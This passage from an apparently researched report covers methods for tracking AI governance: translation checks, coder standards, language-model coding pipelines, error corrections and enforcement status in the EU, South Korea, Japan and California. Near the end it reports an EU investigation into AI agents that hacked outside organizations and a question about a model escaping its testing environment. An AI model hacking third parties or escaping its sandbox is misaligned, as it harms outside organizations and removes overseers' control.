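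3. Where the result differed materially from the original, a person reviewed the passage and, if necessary, an expert resolved it.
4. The dataset stored the original wording beside the English, so that others could check any code.
5. Each record that involved a model received a confidence flag. Two researchers had to validate any record with a low flag.

About one in six of the study's provision records (98 of 587) came from translated text, as did 13 of its 52 definitions. No record had a low-confidence flag at publication. That could mean the translations were good, that the team had resolved the doubtful ones, or that the flags missed some errors.

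Back-translation is good at finding omissions and gross mistakes. If the first model drops the word "not" or turns 10 days into 10 months, the error will usually appear in the back-translation. It is poor at finding errors that the second model reverses. If the first model translates *anquan* as "security" where "safety" would be right, the second will turn "security" back into *anquan*, and the back-translation will match the original. The same happens when *yingdang*, which expresses a duty, becomes "should" and returns as *yingdang*, so the check passes even though the English coder records a duty as advice.

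A second model can also hide a translation error by filling in what a law would normally contain. And both models may have learned the same mistaken convention from the same published translations. Using models from two companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Claude Opus also proposed codes for many of the study's provisions. The researchers checked every proposal, but a researcher who can't read Korean has to judge the code mostly from the English translation. Outside experts on each jurisdiction provided a further check, and their view overrode any model-proposed code it contradicted. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't eliminate translation errors. They found binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess risk only in the EU and South Korea, so the Korean provisions would be a good place for two Korean lawyers to start an independent check.

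### One coder per country

Schwab and colleagues gave each jurisdiction to a single researcher. That makes sense when few researchers read the relevant languages, but it makes differences between laws hard to separate from differences between researchers. If the researcher for Kenya interprets "risk assessment" more broadly than the researcher for Brazil, Kenya will appear to have more provisions even if the laws are identical. If one researcher codes several neighboring countries, that researcher's interpretation will look like a regional pattern.

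The outside experts couldn't correct for differences in how strictly researchers read the texts. An expert on Kenya can name a missing law but doesn't know how strict another researcher was with the Brazilian texts. The Manifesto Project's data have the same flaw, since nearly every manifesto had only one coder. Detailed codebook rules like those of Schwab and colleagues help, but coders can still apply personal standards when they judge, for example, whether harm is "serious".

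Adding more coders per country doesn't necessarily make ratings comparable across countries. Five Kenyan experts who rate only Kenya might agree completely because they share a national idea of what a strong law is. Their agreement wouldn't show whether they use the scale the same way as experts elsewhere.

### V-Dem's model of its experts

V-Dem has worked on this problem for longer than any AI tracker. It tries to ensure that at least three of the five experts on each question are nationals or permanent residents of the country. The experts use scales with verbal labels. For example, the labels for freedom from political killings are "not respected", "weakly respected", "somewhat respected", "mostly respected" and "fully respected".

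Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". They assume that each country has a true level on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives this level with some error, and has personal thresholds at which one grade gives way to the next. The chance that an expert gives grade *k* is:

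P(grade *k*) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

Here z is the country's true level, τₖ is the expert's threshold at the top of grade *k*, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is a cumulative probability curve, such as that of the normal distribution.

Suppose two experts, A and B, grade a government's rules on AI testing as weak, moderate or strong. The true level is 0.6, and both experts typically err by 0.5, but B has higher standards.

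| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold between weak and moderate | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Threshold between moderate and strong | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chance of "weak" | 1% | 27% |
| Chance of "moderate" | 20% | 51% |
| Chance of "strong" | 79% | 21% |

A will probably rate the same rules "strong" that B rates "moderate". If B rates only one country, no statistical method can tell from those grades alone whether B is a strict expert rating a country at 0.6 or a lenient one, like A, rating a country at −0.2. The formula depends on the difference between the threshold and the true level, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change the result.

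V-Dem collects overlapping ratings. About 600 of its experts, or 12 percent, are bridge coders who rate at least one additional country over a long period, and they cover 2.5 countries on average. Another 350 have rated several countries at a single date, usually 2012. If expert B also rates expert A's country and grades it lower than A does, V-Dem's model can attribute some of the gap between the two countries' scores to B's standards.

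Few people know two countries well enough to rate both, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. They name no country or year and contain all the information an expert needs to rate them. Since everyone can rate the same vignette, differences in the ratings must come from the experts. In the first round, in 2015 and 2016, V-Dem presented 116 vignettes to 599 experts from 94 countries. Experts now rate vignettes for a random selection of their questions, typically a fifth. V-Dem replaces vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and it replaced about 20 percent of them in 2018.

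The model combines all of this to estimate each expert's thresholds and reliability, then uses them to estimate the level for each country. It assumes that experts on one country have similar thresholds and that the averages for different countries vary around a world average. Where there is little overlap, it relies on the assumption that experts use the scale alike. Pemstein and colleagues call this a weakness, because the model can't correct a difference in standards that the data don't reveal. For each question, between one and three countries have no link to the rest.

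The fallback is still better than the usual alternative. An earlier type of model started by assuming every country was average. For the Netherlands, it lowered the estimated freedom from political killings in 2013 and 2014, the only years when all the experts agreed there were none. Starting from the experts' average grade corrected the error.

An AI tracker can't match the scale of a project with thousands of experts, but vignettes take little work. A tracker could write a dozen invented provisions, such as a ministry's request that developers test large models and keep the results for two years, and have every coder grade them. This would suit the Africa AI Governance Index, since its fellows score their home countries. Vignettes would correct only for differences in coders' standards. If every expert on a country wrongly believed that a draft law was in force, vignettes wouldn't reveal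 the error.

### Party labels and country names

Coders may also be influenced by who they think wrote a text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each on immigration from election manifestos. They assigned party labels at random and left some statements unlabeled. Coders were more likely to code a statement as favoring immigration when it was labeled as the Greens'. They were less likely to code it as opposing immigration when it was labeled as the populist radical right's. Labels of mainstream center-left and center-right parties had no effect.

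The radical right result is the opposite of what the party's reputation would suggest. Perhaps coders expected harsher language from such a party, so an ordinary restriction seemed mild. Coders also seem to have relied on labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous. In the online appendix, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer report that two of the ten coders, 5 and 8, did not fit their model's assumption that a coder's tendency is the same at every step of the scale. Allowing for this did not change the effects of the labels.

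Many AI policy statements are ambiguous, and a country's reputation could influence how coders read them. A coder who expects the EU to regulate and Japan to advise might read "providers are expected to test" as a duty in a European text and a suggestion in a Japanese one. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody appears to have tested it with AI trackers and coders may react less strongly to countries than to political parties.

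An assistant could reduce the risk by replacing the names of countries, agencies, currencies and laws with neutral descriptions before coders see the text. The descriptions should keep details that affect the code, such as whether a body is an independent regulator with power to fine or an advisory council. Coders who work on AI policy will still recognize some texts, such as the EU AI Act. The language of an untranslated text also hints at its origin, although Spanish and Arabic narrow it down much less than Korean. It makes sense to hide names when coders judge what a text means and restore them when coders judge its legal status, which they can't do without knowing the legal system.

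### A test of agreement across languages

A tracker could measure all of these effects in one study. For each of four languages, say Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish, it would need four coders who read both that language and English. The researchers would select 60 provisions in each language, half of them likely to contain the rare codes that matter most, such as a duty to test before release. They would attach any definitions or exemptions that a provision depends on and hide the names. The coders would work independently from one English codebook, as follows:

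| Coders | Provisions 1–30 | Provisions 31–60 | 12 invented provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Original | English translation | English |
| Pair 2 | English translation | Original | English |

The translations should come from the system the tracker normally uses. No coder would see the same provision twice, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. For each provision, coders would record who must act, the force of the verb, the type of harm and whether the text requires testing.

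The coders in each pair read the same version, so their agreement on originals gives a baseline for how hard the provisions are to code. Comparing coders from different pairs shows how often the original and the translation lead to different codes. If agreement is 85 percent between two readers of the original but 70 percent when one of them reads the translation instead, the translation is the likely cause of the gap. Swapping the versions halfway prevents a strict pair from distorting the result. The researchers should also count the changes in each direction. If twelve duties became recommendations in English and one recommendation became a duty, that would point to a mistranslated verb, whereas six changes each way would look more like ordinary disagreement.

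All 16 coders would grade the 12 invented provisions in English, so differences between language groups on these provisions would reflect the coders' standards. Six of the provisions would carry no country name. For the other six, the researchers would assign country labels at random for each coder, to test whether the labels influence grades as Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found with party labels. Six labelled provisions per coder are enough to detect only a large effect, so the tracker would need to repeat this part with new coders.

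Each coder would code 72 items. At ten minutes per item, that is 12 hours per coder and 192 hours in total, not counting text preparation. With 60 provisions, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a single language and about five for all four languages pooled. The study would therefore detect serious problems in a single language and moderate problems across the four languages together.

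The researchers should decide in advance how to respond to the results. If one verb causes most of the changes, they can add the original term to the codebook and recode the provisions that contain it. If the changes have no pattern, they can publish the error rate and have a second person read the original for rare, important codes. If one language group grades the invented provisions more strictly, they can retrain its coders or adjust the scores with a model like V-Dem's. If a tracker can find only two qualified coders for a language, one coder can replace each pair. This still compares originals with translations, but it doesn't measure how often coders disagree on the same text, so a low score could come from a bad translation or from ordinary disagreement between coders.

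## Using language models as coders

Careful human coding is slow. Schwab and colleagues needed over seven weeks to code 20 jurisdictions. A language model can label thousands of provisions in a day, so a team can code a whole archive and recode it whenever the codebook changes. But a model that misapplies a category will repeat the mistake in every document.

### A pipeline, step by step

Researchers begin by turning the codebook into a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each text. The prompt has to include rules that experienced coders apply from memory, because a model will usually pick an answer when a codebook entry is unclear, whereas a human coder can ask a colleague. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), at Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorted the contents of policy documents into 15 categories of safety activity and published their prompt in *Automated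 Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. The prompt defines an activity as a clear action by a specific actor, gives a description and keywords for each category, and allows only one category per activity. The model must also rate its confidence from 0 to 1 and, if the rating is below 0.6, mark the activity as ambiguous and name the next best category.

A prompt also needs rules that stop the model from marking too much. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, a model graded each mention from 0 to 3. For "agentic" AI, meaning systems that act with some independence, the researchers set the grade at 0 for ordinary workflow automation and for tools that assist human decisions. Strictness makes a large difference to the totals. In 2025, 30.3 percent of the reports had an explicit passage on AI risk, but counting weaker mentions raised the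 figure to 41.2 percent.

The next step is to have the model quote the document in support of every code. Semitsu and colleagues required up to three sentences for each activity, with a page number. A simple program can then check that each quotation appears in the document, and a reviewer can judge the code without rereading the whole text. But a genuine quotation may still not support the code. A model could quote the testing requirement in Japan's purchasing guideline accurately and still wrongly conclude that it applies to all developers. Separate quotations for who must act, what they must do and who is exempt would make that mistake easier to spot. Quotations don't help with provisions that the model missed, because a "no" comes without a passage to check.

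Models can also give different answers to the same question, so a careful team codes each text several times. If only three of five runs find a testing duty, a person should read the passage. Repeated runs measure only consistency, the weakest of the reliability tests that Benoit ranks. The team should also record the exact version of the model. If the team switches versions, an apparent rise in safety commitments might come entirely from the switch. Coding the same old documents with both versions would show the size of that effect.

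Finally, people check a sample of the codes. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, GPT-5.2 decided whether each passage acknowledged a risk and, if so, which of 24 risks it was. Reviewers independently coded a random sample of passages to test whether the model did at least as well as people. That was a modest standard for some codes, because agreement between the human reviewers ranged from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72. A reviewer then looked at the model's labels, the quotations and the original documents before deciding whether a company had acknowledged each risk. This kind of review removes many wrong labels but is less likely to find risks that the model missed.

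### The MIT and CSET map

MIT and CSET used a pipeline of this type to recode AGORA for MIT's map. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues announced the pilot in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025). According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's April 2026 update, which has the same title, covers over 1,000 documents and six sets of categories, including risks, industry sectors and the stages of an AI system's life.

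Six documents are very few for choosing among five models, especially for rare categories. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the project's codes for 684 US federal documents. The model marked 38 of them as covering AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. At that rate, six documents drawn at random would include no example about 71 percent of the time. The model found risks from interactions between AI systems in only nine documents, which raises the figure to 92 percent. The pilot could therefore show which model was best at common topics, but probably not which was best at the risks that interest safety researchers most. All six documents came from American jurisdictions, so the pilot also didn't test the models on foreign law.

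The project's rubric scores a document 1 if it never mentions a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out clear measures, typically in at least a paragraph. An unofficial summary, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the team switched from a five-point scale to a three-point one because it was more reliable, and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

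The rubric also separates a risk from the measures for managing it. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that can't keep up with AI. A document that sets up an oversight board shouldn't count as covering this risk unless it describes how such a board might fail. The distinction is hard to apply. MIT warns that the model tends to find coverage where governance-related language merely appears, and this would affect governance failure most, since nearly every policy document contains such language. The model marked governance failure in 267 of the 684 federal documents, more than any other risk except security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and some of those 267 probably just describe an oversight body without discussing how it might fail.

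Hung and colleagues' appendix appears to swap the definitions of two categories. The description of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is about cyber weapons and mass harm, while the description of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is about cheating and scams. If the mistake is only in the appendix, the codes are unaffected. If it was also in the prompt, the model would have had to choose between a category's name and its definition, and the counts of 160 documents on fraud and 112 on weapons would be hard to interpret. A human coder would probably have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

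The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its patterns as indicative, spot-checks for misclassifications, and is conducting a systematic validation study. Hung and colleagues also call for fuller validation and for ways to carry the uncertainty of the codes into later estimates. Until that work is done, the map is a reasonable guide to which topics American AI policy mentions often, but not to small differences in how often it mentions them.

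### Five models, ten documents

Semitsu and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the safety activities from ten documents, including a 2023 US executive order, South Korea's Framework Act and a French national strategy. Five other models then compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with each of the other nine documents, scoring similarity from 0 to 5 in each of 15 categories. The scores depended substantially on the model, even with identical prompts and settings. They varied widely on the labeling and tracing of AI-generated content, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed with each other especially often.

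The test probably understates the problem, because all five models worked from the same list of extracted activities and so could not disagree about what the documents contained. A tracker's pipeline also has to extract the activities. However, all five were models that anyone can download, and stronger models might agree more.

Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the nine pairs by hand. The models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed well and that the models were badly calibrated. But the experts' published scores differ from one another by about 0.8 points on average, so a model that was one point off did nearly as well as another expert would have, while a model that was two points off did much worse. The experts had seen model-written summaries and comparisons before they scored, which may have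 pulled their scores together. A better prompt might close part of the gap between models and experts, since the one used had no worked examples and little guidance on what separates a 2 from a 3.

Semitsu and colleagues used Japanese for the prompts, category descriptions and outputs, although some of the documents, such as the British agenda, are in English. They didn't repeat the test in another language, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from working in Japanese. *Introducing HALC* reported better results for party manifestos, but sorting statements by topic is easier than judging how similar two governments' policies are.

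### Similarity scores for 883 documents

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used a different kind of model to score 883 AGORA documents from American public bodies. They call it "rubric-calibrated" and in places "domain-trained", but they didn't train it. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. They wrote 31 short descriptions of what a policy might contain, grouped under five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They then cut the documents into overlapping 200-word pieces and measured how closely each piece matched each description. A document's score for each description came from its best-matching piece.

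The method is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it isn't suited to counting commitments, because a section requiring developers to test a model and one exempting them from testing would both closely match a description of testing. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the scores indicate whether a topic is present, but not a provision's legal force or whether it promotes, restricts or exempts something.

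Carvão and colleagues also gave the same rubric to commercial models and found that these "flatten" policies by concentrating on the main theme. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the embedding method gave 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. Gemini's scores may still be right, because a competition law arguably should score far higher on competition than on industrial policy, and the researchers note that embeddings tend to push scores toward the middle of the range. Deciding which method is more accurate would require human coding of the same law.

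The embedding method, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 found similar numbers for three of the five goals across the 883 documents. They differed mainly on whether a document was chiefly about safety or national security, a distinction needed to count safety commitments. Even the 20 documents the team had chosen as good examples of safety policy scored slightly higher on national security, averaging 54.7 against 53.3 for safety. The human check consisted of spot checks against AGORA's tags, so it can't establish which of the three methods separated the two correctly.

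### Why agreement between models proves little

Several models can agree on a wrong score when they all see the same incomplete text, so the common practice of treating agreement as a sign of accuracy can mislead. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) had three models score 34 files of instructions for AI agents and treats their convergence as a preliminary check on reliability. Some of the files had fewer than ten lines and mainly pointed to another document. These scored 0 on their own and between 2.0 and 3.5 once the researchers followed the pointer. Three models that see only the short file could agree perfectly on 0, although the rules exist elsewhere. The same error can occur with laws that leave the details of testing to an annex.

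Models are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text and every model in a coding project receives the same prompt. Suppose 5 percent of provisions belong in a category, and two models each correctly mark 90 percent of those and wrongly mark 5 percent of the rest. If their mistakes are unrelated, the models will agree on about 90 percent of all provisions. If their mistakes are identical, they will agree on every provision, but the second model will add no information, so higher agreement can mean a weaker check.

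The same reasoning applies to majority voting, which Semitsu and colleagues recommend. If three such models made unrelated mistakes, the majority would mark 5.5 percent of provisions, close to the true 5 percent, but if they all made the same mistakes, it would mark 9.25 percent, as one model would. Voting is still worthwhile because it removes the quirks of a single model. It won't remove a tendency the models share, such as finding coverage wherever a text mentions governance. Only a comparison with careful human coding can reveal such a tendency.

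### How errors distort comparisons

A model can make many small errors and still rank countries correctly, but it will usually make them look more alike than they are. The size of the effect depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of provisions in a category that the model marks, and specificity is the share of provisions outside it that the model leaves unmarked. If *p* is the true share of provisions in the category, then:

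coded share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

This is the formula for human coders given earlier, but with separate accuracies for "yes" and "no". Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and two countries in which 5 and 20 percent of provisions on AI require testing:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 20% |
| Correctly marked | 4.5% | 18% |
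| Wrongly marked | 4.75% | 4% |
| Coded share | 9.25% | 22% |

Country B's share of testing provisions is four times country A's, but in the model's codes it is only 2.4 times as large. Nearly all of this distortion comes from wrongly marked provisions, which make up more than half of those marked in country A. Missed provisions lower both shares by the same tenth, so they don't change the ratio. If people reviewed everything the model marked and removed the mistakes, the shares would be 4.5 and 18 percent, which restores the fourfold gap. They would have to read only 9 percent of country A's provisions and 22 percent of country B's, so for rare categories this is probably the improvement that takes the least work.

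### Correcting the totals

If researchers know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For country A, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5 percent. Epidemiologists have used the correction for medical screening tests since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978.

The result depends heavily on specificity when a category is rare. The next table applies the correction to three counts from Hung and colleagues' study. The sensitivity of 0.90 and both specificity values are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of the project's model.

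| Risk | Documents marked, of 684 | Coded share | Corrected, specificity 0.95 | Corrected, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 9 | 1.3% | below zero | 0.4% |

According to the codes, American federal documents cover dangerous capabilities about three times as often as AI that pursues its own goals. The true ratio would be a little under four if the specificity were 0.99, but about 23 if it were 0.95. Anyone arguing that Congress neglects loss of control would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

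A corrected share below zero is impossible, so the specificity for the last category must be higher than 0.95. Even if all nine marks were mistakes, the model would have wrongly marked only 1.3 percent of the documents. The error rate may be much higher for categories with looser vocabulary. If the model wrongly found governance failure in 20 percent of the documents that don't discuss it, the coded share of 39 percent would correspond to a true share of 27 percent. A team therefore needs separate error rates for each category.

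Those rates are only estimates from the reference sample. Suppose researchers carefully code 400 randomly chosen provisions, 20 of which belong in the category. If the model caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly marked 19 of the other 380, its measured sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. With so few positive cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.99. The specificity estimate is more precise, but an error of two percentage points still matters. If the model places 9.25 percent of provisions in the category and its sensitivity is 0.90, a specificity of 0.93 would put the true share at 2.7 percent, and 0.97 would put it at 7.2 percent.

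The correction also assumes that error rates are the same everywhere, which is doubtful when texts differ in language and legal style. Suppose two countries both have a true share of 10 percent, but the model's specificity is 0.95 for one and 0.90 for the other, perhaps because the second country's laws contain more general language on oversight. The coded shares would be 13.5 and 18 percent. Correcting both with the first country's error rates gives 10 and 15.3 percent, which widens the false gap from 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points. GPT-4o's lower accuracy on translated European Parliament speeches is a reason to take this risk seriously. A tracker that covers several languages needs a reference sample for each.

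The correction can be no more accurate than the reference codes. If the people who coded the sample all counted purchasing rules as duties on developers, the corrected total would include that mistake.

### Combining human and model codes

Newer methods avoid the assumption of constant error rates. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed a similar approach, design-based supervised learning, in the same year. Both start with model codes for every document and careful human codes for a random sample. The simplest version is:

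estimate = model's share in the whole collection + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

Suppose a model marks 9.25 percent of 20,000 provisions. In the random sample of 400 described above, people find 20 provisions that belong in the category, while the model marks 37. The difference is −17 out of 400, or −4.25 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.25 − 4.25 = 5 percent. The method requires that researchers choose the sample at random, or at least know each provision's chance of selection, and that the human codes are right. It doesn't depend on why the model erred or whether it erred more in some countries.

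For a rare category, the gain over human coding can be small. The 400 human codes alone would give an estimate of 5 percent with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The simple combined estimate has a slightly larger margin, about 2.2 points, because the model makes 21 mistakes in a sample with only 20 true cases. Giving the model's codes less weight when they are noisy reduces the margin to about 1.6 points. A more accurate model helps more. With a specificity of 0.99, even the simple estimate would have a margin of about 1.2 points.

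Researchers can also narrow the margin of error without reading more provisions. If they draw 200 of the 400 provisions from those the model marked and 200 from the rest, then weight each group by its real size, the margin falls to roughly 1.1 points. The figure is approximate because they should expect only about one missed provision among the 200 unmarked ones.

These estimates describe the whole collection. To compare 20 countries with similar precision, a tracker would need about 400 human-coded provisions per country, or 8,000 in total. At ten minutes per provision, that is more than 1,300 hours for one category, although coders could cover several categories in the same reading. A small team would probably have to correct only the few most important categories, such as a duty to test before release, and publish the others as uncorrected model output.

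## Separating stated commitments from enforced ones

A tracker could code every policy text correctly and still mislead readers about whether companies have to test their models. A government can publish a rule and then postpone it, leave its regulator without staff, or never check compliance. Trackers therefore also need to record what happens after publication.

### Eight variables

| Variable | Evidence that settles it | What it leaves open |
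|---|---|---|
| Announced | A speech, press release or strategy | Whether a text will follow |
| Drafted | A published bill or draft rule | Whether it will pass |
| Enacted | A text with final approval | When its duties start |
| In force | The start date of each duty | Whether anyone can enforce it yet |
| Responsible body named | A legal text that names an authority | Whether the authority can do the job |
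| Body funded and empowered | Budget and staff; powers to demand documents, order changes and fine | Whether it uses them |
| Checks made | Information requests, inspections, model tests | Whether anything changed as a result |
| Penalties imposed | Orders, fines, withdrawn products or licenses | Whether they deter other companies |

A single scale that puts a country at "stage five" would work only if each stage on this list required the one before it. The eight yes-or-no variables would then produce just nine of the 256 possible patterns. Real governments don't fit those nine. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models that companies choose to submit, although no law gives it a mandate to do so. It therefore makes checks without any enacted duty. South Korea has a law in force and a ministry with the power to fine, but has put the fines on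 hold.

Two of the variables also cover more than one fact each. "In force" needs a date for each duty, because parts of a single law can take effect at different times over several years. "Funded and empowered" combines two conditions that are often not met together. The British institute has staff but no powers, and a regulator with large powers may have too few people to use them.

### The twenty-jurisdiction study

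The best evidence on the first five variables comes from Schwab and colleagues. They studied what they call AI middle powers, places with some influence over how AI is used but no company building the most advanced models. To check that the sample was varied, they scored the 19 countries on economic weight, defense, resources and computing, diplomacy, democratic and AI institutions, and participation in international AI governance. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no large gaps. However, the team chose the countries deliberately and warns against generalizing from them.

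They looked for provisions in four governance areas, which follow a possible harm from prediction to aftermath:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to assess risks to a whole system, sector or society
- **Evaluation and verification:** duties to measure what a model does, or to check claims about it
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, and arrangements for noticing breaches
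- **Serious incident reporting:** duties to notify someone after serious harm

The 101 instruments produced 587 records, of which 382 are provisions and 205 are confirmed absences. The number of jurisdictions that seem to govern general-purpose AI falls quickly as the test gets harder:

| Test | Jurisdictions, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Provisions in at least one area | 19 |
| Provisions in at least three areas | 16 |
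| Provisions in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| Binding, economy-wide AI law in all four areas | 1 |

EU law applies directly in France and Germany, and whether it counts toward their totals affects every row except the first. The paper's abstract gives sixteen jurisdictions with three or more areas, but its conclusion gives fifteen. The summary grid suggests that this is because fifteen qualify on their own provisions and Germany qualifies only if EU law counts. The eleven in the third row include France and Germany only because of EU law, and the figure would be nine without it. The last two rows leave out EU law for both countries, and counting it would raise the figures from five to seven and from one to three. Chile is among the sixteen because of one bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

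Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own but name only nine. The tenth may be the United Arab Emirates, whose two binding provisions come from the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

Strong wording is a poor indicator of legal force. Of the 382 provisions, 94 are worded as requirements, but most of those are outside binding law. Another 126 are recommendations from bodies with no power to enforce them. The provisions are also often incomplete. A reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, but only three of the 27 reporting provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no means of detecting a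 breach.

The wording of Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act may explain why the study reports no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU in its abstract but counts a Korean one in its results section. Under the article, companies that provide high-impact AI are to *make efforts* to get their systems verified or certified in advance. A coder could classify this as binding because it is in a law, or as closer to encouragement because it only calls for effort. It seems safer to leave Article 30 out of any count of countries that require testing.

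Schwab and colleagues also recorded 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Of these, 31 are specific to AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers. One of the four, a Kenyan commissioner's office, has only been proposed in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results.

The most important caveat is that all of this describes only texts. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies file reports, whether authorities read them, or whether people obey rules that look weak on paper. They interviewed experts on only three countries, Canada, Chile and Japan, and relied on written reviews by experts for the rest. Their data on public bodies cover legal powers but not staff, budgets or technical skill. They closed the dataset on 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's most important enforcement powers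 began, so even its strongest case was a rule no one could yet enforce.

### Four jurisdictions on every variable

The next table applies the variables to one instrument from each of four places: the EU's duties on general-purpose models, South Korea's Framework Act, Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI, and California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced models. It shows their status as of early December 2026.

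| Variable | European Union | South Korea | Japan | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced and drafted | Proposal in 2021; rules on general-purpose models added later | Several bills, merged in 2024 | Version 2.0 published June 2026 | Bill introduced January 2025 |
| Enacted | 2024 | January 2025 | Not a law | September 2025 |
| In force | Duties since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | January 2026 | Applies to government purchases | January 2026 |
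| Body named | AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministries' own AI officers | Emergency services office; attorney general |
| Powers | Demand documents, test models, order changes, fine | Investigate, order corrections, fine | Decline to buy | Sue for penalties |
| Checks made | Information requests since August 2026 | Guidance first | Check sheets; use in practice unknown | Official summary of incidents not due until 2027 |
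| Penalties | None announced | On hold | None available | Unknown |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, gain access to the models, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Office can also have a model taken off the market.

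Enforcement capacity is harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 as the size of the evaluation unit, so the headline could lead readers to mistake one unit for the whole enforcement staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover the same jobs, so their ratio would not reliably measure the shortfall.

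The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers from now on (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the dialogue works, companies may fix problems without any public record of a penalty.

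By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. A legal duty can be in force and have a funded regulator while it remains unclear whether the duty applies to the most important events. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had already complained that the EU learned of one such incident from a company's blog post, as 高 reports. The Act does require providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no fixed deadline, which makes a breach hard to prove.

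Other parts of the same Act apply from different dates. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. A grace period for machine-readable labels on AI-generated content ended the same day. It covered systems already on the market before 2 August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

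National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and they are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. A single "in force" entry for the EU AI Act would hide all of these differences.

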